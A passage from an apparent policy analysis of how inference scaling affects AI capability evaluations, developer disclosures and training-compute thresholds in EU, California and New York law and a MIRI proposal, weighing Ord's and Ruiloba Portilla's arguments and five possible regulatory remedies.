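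A capability curve covers, at least roughly, the high-compute modes that users build themselves by running many attempts and selecting the best answer. Requiring a separate card for every mode would leave these out, because nobody publishes cards for them. But the curve can miss gains from the particular way a mode coordinates its attempts, so a developer should still test the finished mode if it does more than use extra tokens.

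GPT-5.5 Pro runs the same model as GPT-5.5 with parallel compute. OpenAI generally relied on its tests of GPT-5.5, but tested Pro separately where the extra compute "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". This saves money on tests where the extra compute is unlikely to matter, but the developer must judge in advance which tests those are. A few cheap tests of both versions would be a better basis for that judgement.

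### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets". A budget is large enough when extra tokens no longer increase the model's reach (the share of tasks it can solve). AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports reach and reliability at each, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too few tokens.

The minimum depends on the model as well as the benchmark. In this invented example, 10 million tokens is enough for the old model but not for the new one.

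| Budget per attempt | Reach of the old model | Reach of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 20% | 30% |
| 10 million tokens | 34% | 48% |
| 100 million tokens | 35% | 60% |

The new model leads by 14 points at 10 million tokens and by 25 points at 100 million, where it may still be improving. An evaluator who kept the old model's minimum budget would miss almost half of that lead. Evaluators therefore need to recheck the minimum with each generation of models.

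A flat stretch can also be misleading because success may appear only at a large budget, as with The Last Ones. An evaluator should therefore check how many runs hit the cap before choosing a minimum.

McFadyen and colleagues ask evaluators to justify the whole protocol, including the budget and any feedback, by the situation that the test represents. They also recommend reporting gains in reach, reliability and efficiency separately.

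### What evaluators and developers can disclose cheaply

The main argument against testing at many settings is cost. GPT-6 Astra's eight ARC-AGI-3 runs in the table cost about $226,000 in total, and running the previous model as well could double that. An independent evaluator with dozens of models to test can't afford to do this for every benchmark.

Evaluators can use fewer tokens in several ways. A single long run gives results for every smaller budget, and AISI reserves its very large budgets for the hardest tasks. An evaluator can also continue only the failed runs that hit the cap. In the TerminalBench test without feedback, each model made 430 attempts, and about 148 of them used up their 10 million tokens. Extending those to 30 million would take at most 3 billion more tokens, while rerunning all 430 with the higher cap could take up to 12.9 billion.

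A random sample of tasks is enough for a rough comparison with the previous model. Using a quarter of the tasks cuts the cost by three quarters and roughly doubles the margin of error. That margin is too wide to confirm a 2-point lead but narrow enough to check whether most of a 20-point jump disappears at equal budgets. Running a few tasks with thinking off is cheaper still, because the answers are usually shorter.

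Most of the checklist doesn't cover training methods, which developers also want to keep private. Any paying customer can measure a public model's token use, cost and score at different settings, so publishing them gives competitors little they couldn't find out themselves. Developers can also keep part of a scaffold private. ARC Prize briefly described what the adapted scaffold preserves between requests without revealing OpenAI's hidden reasoning.

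Information about the base model is more sensitive, but a developer could say only whether the model is new. That would reveal little about the training recipe and still tell forecasters whether pretraining could have contributed to the gain. The developer could also give RL compute as a rough share of pretraining compute instead of an exact figure.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
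|---|---|
| Under 10% | Less than 1.8 times as much |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8 to 5.5 times as much |
| Over 100% | More than 5.5 times as much |

Even these broad bands would show whether RL could keep growing quickly without a large increase in the whole training bill.

Scores from just before the RL stage would be the most useful to disclose but are probably the hardest to obtain, because they would show competitors how well each stage worked. A developer could instead show those scores to an outside evaluator, who would publish only a range for RL's share of the gain. METR's work with Anthropic's internal data shows that such access is possible, though the redactions limit what readers can check. The evaluator should therefore at least publish its method, the budgets it used and how much its conclusion depends on the withheld data.

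## What inference scaling does to training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers need to decide which models deserve scrutiny before anyone can test them, and the European Union, California and New York all use training compute to do this. Inference scaling weakens the link between training compute and what a model can do.

### Why laws start with training compute

Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they can estimate training compute before a model exists, whereas a capability test can only be run afterwards. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should make this estimate before the large pretraining run begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Training compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number.

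Capability has tended to rise with training compute. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this relationship let regulators set thresholds that covered a handful of systems and left most of the industry alone.

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, and the European threshold creates only a presumption. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In California and New York, the compute figure is part of the legal definition, so the law does not cover a model below it, however capable the model is.

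### What counts towards each threshold

The table also includes a 2026 proposal from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence. The team wants countries to agree that nobody will build superintelligence until it can be done safely. Ruiloba Portilla describes the proposal's three limits.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What happens above it |
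|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties, and large developers must also file a disclosure statement |
| MIRI proposal, all training runs | 10^22 | The developer must declare the run, get approval and accept oversight |
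| MIRI proposal, post-training runs | 10^23 | Prohibited |
| MIRI proposal, all training runs | 10^24 | Prohibited |

Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes RL, although the guidelines don't mention it by name. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Compute used for | Does it count in the EU? |
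|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and RL | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training an older model whose parameters the new model starts from | Yes |
| Training a parent model whose answers the new model learns from | No |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a separate reward model, which scores attempts during RL | No |
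| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Serving customers | No, because the Act covers work to improve the model before deployment |

California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither law mentions synthetic data, so it is less clear than in Europe whether the compute used to generate it counts.

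MIRI's separate limit on post-training matters because someone could take an existing powerful base model and improve it considerably with an RL run far below the limit of 10^24 operations. The RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 10^23 operations, roughly the most MIRI would allow for post-training. Ord estimates that the post-training of xAI's Grok 4 used about 10^26 operations, a thousand times MIRI's post-training limit and roughly equal to the whole Californian threshold.

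### A model close to the European line

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^24 for RL. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which passes the European threshold only because RL counts. It is 11% of the threshold in California and New York. The MIRI proposal would prohibit the model on two grounds, since the pretraining is nine times the general limit and the RL is 20 times the post-training limit.

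Even the European result is uncertain, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. An honest developer could therefore report as little as 8.5 × 10^24 operations and stay below the threshold.

The result also changes if one company releases the pretrained model and an unrelated company adds the RL. The first company's model is below the threshold at 9 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, the second company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, here 3 × 10^24. The RL uses only 2 × 10^24, so neither company automatically has the duties a single developer would have had. The Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities.

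The American laws may leave a similar gap, because they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. It is less clear how the law treats a company that does a lot of RL on someone else's model.

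Now suppose customers give the model five million tasks that take 2 × 10^18 operations each. These tasks use another 10^25 operations, almost as many as all of its training, and none of them count. But if the developer runs a million such tasks to produce private training data for its next model, those 2 × 10^24 operations count towards the next model's total in Europe. Whether a computation counts there therefore depends on how the developer uses the output.

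### Ord's first argument: buying capability at deployment

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord made two arguments about training-compute thresholds, which he revised in October. The first is that users can raise a model's capability after training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. Its training compute would be far below every threshold now in law, but it would have the capabilities of a model far above them.

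This is most worrying when someone cares about only a few tasks. Suppose the smaller model has 20 billion active parameters and normally uses 100,000 tokens per task, or 4 × 10^15 operations. With 10,000 times more inference compute, each task takes a billion tokens and 4 × 10^19 operations. Ten such tasks need less than a millionth of the compute for a training run of 10^27 operations, and it would take about 25 million tasks to match that run. A criminal with one target could therefore use inference in place of training a larger model and need far less total compute, but a company with millions of customers might not save any.

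However, the figure of 10,000 is optimistic. In Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, the only single technique that replaced a thousandfold increase in training was repeated attempts at problems whose answers were easy to check, and it needed a million times more inference compute. When answers were hard to check, repeated attempts replaced at most a tenfold increase in training. Ord also points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, but these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model keeps improving over that range.

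Ord accepts that scores often stop rising after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and that the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. He concludes that inference scaling complicates compute thresholds, but he does not conclude that regulators should abandon them.

### Ord's second argument: inference as training

A developer can also use inference to produce training data for a stronger model. In the simplest version, a reasoning model writes many proofs or programs, software checks them, and the developer adds the best ones to the next pretraining run. This makes up for a shortage of good text and lets pretraining keep growing.

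In a more powerful version, called iterated distillation and amplification, the developer repeatedly gives a model extra inference compute to improve its performance, then trains a model to give equally good answers without the extra compute. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, searching thousands of positions before each move, and then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 40 days and 29 million games, its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s, so the final program played at a professional level even without search.

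Ord was unsure whether this would work for language models, since the gains might run out quickly or each round might take too long. As of October 2025, he knew of no laboratory that had successfully used the full method on them.

Some of this inference would count as training compute in Europe, but the amount depends on how the developer organizes the rounds. Suppose there are five rounds, each using 2 × 10^24 operations to generate private data and 10^24 to train on it. If the developer keeps training the same model, all five rounds count and the total is 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If each round instead trains a new model from scratch on the previous model's answers, training the earlier models doesn't count. The last model's total is only 3 × 10^24, even though it depends on all five rounds.

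Ord was more concerned about secrecy. He wrote that the European threshold requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market, so a laboratory could make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that plans to sell a model in Europe may have to notify the Commission before training ends, but a model that a company trains only for its own research could still escape notice.

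California and New York are stricter about internal use. Their laws apply as soon as a developer starts training a model that it intends to take above 10^26 operations. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models. These summaries give officials some warning that the public does not get, though they don't reveal how capable an internal model is.

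### Ruiloba Portilla's reply

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla used public benchmark data to argue that the first of Ord's arguments is weaker than it looks. He found that extra tokens brought diminishing returns for models from every period he examined, and that models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. He concluded that training compute still limits what a model can achieve, so thresholds remain useful. He wrote the analysis during a fellowship with the MIRI team, whose proposal depends on such thresholds, but he states that it doesn't necessarily represent the organization's views.

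He was replying to a stronger claim than the one Ord made in October. He quotes Ord as warning that inference scaling could "derail the current paradigm" of governance through compute thresholds. Both now agree that the thresholds are still useful and that regulators should account for inference.

Answering Ord's argument requires evidence that scores stop rising altogether, not just that returns diminish. Returns per token diminish even when every tenfold increase in inference adds the same number of points, and Ord's example multiplies inference by 10,000, which is four tenfold increases.

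Some of the curves do flatten, but at much smaller token budgets than a determined user could afford. When Ruiloba Portilla compared models that score 70% on GPQA Diamond, for example, the higher token count was 1.6 million for all 198 questions, or at most about 8,000 tokens per question. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on their capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten models were still improving at that limit.

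Each curve also combines different models, so it can flatten even if every one of them would still improve with more tokens. The data leave out repeated attempts with a way to select the best answer. Ruiloba Portilla mentions this as a subject for further study, but the omission is serious because repeated attempts are one of the easiest ways to spend a very large amount on a single task.

His finding that models with more training score higher at any given number of tokens is more reliable, and it fits the matched comparison of the two gpt-oss models. But a regulator wants to know whether a model below the threshold can use a large token budget to do what a model above it does with an ordinary one. His data suggest that it sometimes can. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations matched models trained with about 10^25 by using 14 times as many tokens.

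There is little evidence, on the other hand, that extra inference can make up for a shortfall of three orders of magnitude in training compute. Snell and colleagues found that extra inference helped little on the hardest problems, and Jones found that training and search could replace each other only within limits. On tasks where extra tokens help, therefore, a model about one order of magnitude below a threshold can plausibly match one at the threshold, but a much smaller model probably can't. The data come mostly from science, mathematics and programming tests with checkable answers, so the gap could be different for tasks such as planning a biological attack.

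### The partial concession on training data

Ruiloba Portilla found Ord's second argument harder to dismiss. He pointed to two trends. The cost of running a set of benchmarks has fallen very quickly, so generating reasoning for training has probably become much cheaper too. Developers also train smaller models on more data than would give the best performance for a given amount of training compute. Relative to that optimum, model size has roughly halved every 15 months, and smaller models generate text more cheaply.

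These trends make it easier to use inference for training, but they don't show that a self-improving loop exists, because a company that only wanted to serve customers cheaply would also choose smaller models. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his data can't show whether any laboratory runs such a loop.

A commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argued in January 2025 that much of the point of models like o1 was to produce training data. The commenter thought that search improves performance quickly, but that the gains soon level off and the developer then needs a better model to guide the search. If that is right, this plateau weakens Ord's first argument but gives developers a reason to use inference to generate training data, as his second argument describes. A threshold that counts data generation would then matter more than one that tries to count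 customers' inference.

### Five possible remedies

Each remedy needs different evidence about where a model's capabilities come from.

| Remedy | Evidence it needs | How someone could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Count all post-training | RL compute, including generated attempts and data | Split the training between companies, or train a new model on an old one's answers |
| Lower the threshold to leave a margin for inference | How much inference replaces how much training on dangerous tasks | Use a model that is below even the lower line, with a still larger budget |
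| Test capabilities at stated budgets | Scores at several budgets, but no split between pretraining and RL | Test with too few tokens or a weak scaffold |
| Use company revenue or spending | Financial records, but nothing about the source of a model's gains | Develop the model in a company with little revenue, or have a partner pay for the chips |
| Limit large-scale inference | How much extra inference adds on dangerous tasks | Spread the work over many accounts, or run a downloaded model |

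### Counting all post-training

The three existing laws already count RL compute, but they still have gaps to close, and that compute needs to be measured properly. Regulators could add together the compute of companies that work on the same model. They could also count part of a parent model's training compute when a new model is trained mainly on the parent's answers. This second change would be hard to design, because many unrelated models may learn from one parent, and counting the parent's full training compute toward each of them would put many small models over the threshold.

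RL is also harder to measure than pretraining. The Commission lets providers estimate compute from their hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, run RL for 30 days. At 40% utilization, they perform about 10^25 operations, which reaches the European threshold without any pretraining. At 10%, they perform 2.6 × 10^24. Since generating text one token at a time often leaves chips partly idle, a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose a low utilization figure. Regulators should therefore also ask for token counts, which give an independent estimate of the compute used.

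Counting post-training would not deal with Ord's first argument at all, because it leaves out everything users do with the finished model.

### Lower thresholds with a margin for inference

A regulator could choose a lower line by deciding how much extra inference it wants to allow for:

new threshold = old threshold / 10^(orders of magnitude of extra inference / exchange rate)

The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude of inference needed to replace one of training. If a regulator lowered the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to account for 100 times more inference, an exchange rate of 2 would give a new threshold of 10^24. Ruiloba Portilla's data imply a rate of 1.16 when inference is measured in tokens, which would give a threshold of about 1.9 × 10^23. The Commission already uses 10^23 as its guide for what counts as a general-purpose model, so almost every general-purpose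 model would then count as a systemic risk.

Ord suggests a narrower version that keeps the usual threshold at 10^26 operations of pretraining but applies a lower one, such as 10^24, to models that developers have post-trained to use a lot of inference. By the two exchange rates above, this hundredfold margin covers about 200 to 10,000 times more inference. Ord warns that it would complicate the rules. It might also limit the number of regulated models less than he intended, because post-training for long reasoning is now common and the lower threshold would apply to most new models. It would still miss a model without such training that someone runs thousands of times with an automatic check on the answers.

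Political pressure in Europe seems to go the other way. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. If the Commission raises the threshold to keep the number of models manageable, more models that become dangerous only with large inference budgets will fall below it.

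LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 but had given a lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. That order is unfortunate, because the Commission can use those criteria to designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, and the law depends on them more as the threshold rises.

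California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets the first condition better than the second, and a margin based on a disputed exchange rate would also be hard to verify.

### Capability tests at stated budgets

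A capability test measures what the law is concerned with, and the regulator only needs to know how the score changes with the inference budget, not whether the capability came from pretraining, RL or inference. Ord considers this approach possible under the EU AI Act, because the Commission can designate models by capability, but not under SB 53 as it stands. He also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

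The law would have to specify more than one budget. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, and those at small budgets what people with fewer resources could do. A model that provides dangerous help for $10 may need stronger safeguards than one that does so for $100,000, even if both eventually reach the same score.

Under the current European procedure, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can use benchmark results to argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The guidelines strongly advise the provider to include information such as the model's size, expected use of tools and context length, but they don't mention the token budget of the tests. A provider could compare its model's scores from a small budget with the leading models' published scores from a large one. Suppose its model scores 45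 with 100,000 tokens and 60 with 10 million, and the leading model's published score is 62. Reporting only the 45 would make the model look far behind, although it nearly matches the leading model at the large budget. The Commission could fix this by requiring scores at matched budgets.

Tests can't completely replace the compute threshold, because they come after most of the training and cost too much to run on every model. It is better to use compute to identify the models that need expensive tests, and to run cheaper tests on a sample of models just below the threshold to check whether it is still in the right place. If several of those models reach the dangerous level at realistic budgets, the regulator has direct evidence that the threshold is too high, and doesn't need to estimate a general exchange rate between training and inference compute.

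### Revenue and spending

California and New York impose additional duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company must also meet the training-compute threshold for these duties to apply. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train is outside both laws, however much inference its products use.

A law could instead cover any company that spends a large amount on AI development, whichever models it trains. Ord thinks company-based rules like this are more attractive because inference during training happens in secret. They would cover pretraining, RL, data generation and internal research together, so a developer couldn't avoid them by moving compute from one stage to another. They would not help with a small group that downloads a model and spends heavily running it on a single task.

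Revenue is a poor measure of a young company's ability to build dangerous models. A laboratory can raise billions from investors and still be below a revenue limit because it hasn't sold anything. Avoiding the limit by moving the work to a subsidiary is harder, because the American laws count the revenue of affiliated companies together.

Spending is closer to what matters, but New York has moved away from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the original law applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered smaller models if a developer had spent at least $5 million on transferring a frontier model's capabilities to them. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law dropped both tests. The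 second test was aimed at models that learn from a stronger model's answers, which a threshold on training compute can easily miss.

A fixed sum also buys more compute each year. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, runs at 40% utilization and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then costs about $139 million. If the price of compute falls by 30% in a year, the same run costs $97 million, and a developer could pass the compute threshold while staying below a spending limit of $100 million. A spending test would need regular adjustment and a clear rule on whether it includes failed experiments, staff and inference.

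### Limits on large-scale inference

The most direct response to Ord's first argument would be to regulate inference. Regulators could require cloud providers to identify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, or require developers to review tasks that use very large amounts of compute before running them. But a limit on total use would mostly affect popular products, because five million ordinary tasks use 10^25 operations, while the ten extreme tasks in the earlier example use only 4 × 10^20.

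A limit per task would be better targeted but easier to avoid. Suppose the limit is 10^20 operations, or 500 million tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters. A user who wanted to use ten times as much compute could make ten separate attempts and keep the best result. This works well if the user can easily check the answers, but less well when the task needs one long chain of dependent steps, because each new attempt has to start again unless the user saves the intermediate work. Before choosing a limit, a regulator would therefore need capability curves for dangerous tasks, measured both with one long attempt and with many short ones.

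Enforcement is also harder for inference than for training. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, while inference can run in many smaller data centres and through many companies. Ord expects that monitoring data centres or requiring cloud providers to identify their customers will therefore be less effective. Nobody can enforce a developer's limits on a model that people have downloaded and run on their own chips.

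For models that only the developer can run, a reporting rule is more practical than a ban. The developer already counts tokens for billing, so it can find unusually large tasks and check whether they involve cyberattacks or weapons. It can also report how much inference it uses to train its own models, which would give regulators some of the evidence on Ord's second argument that is missing from public data.
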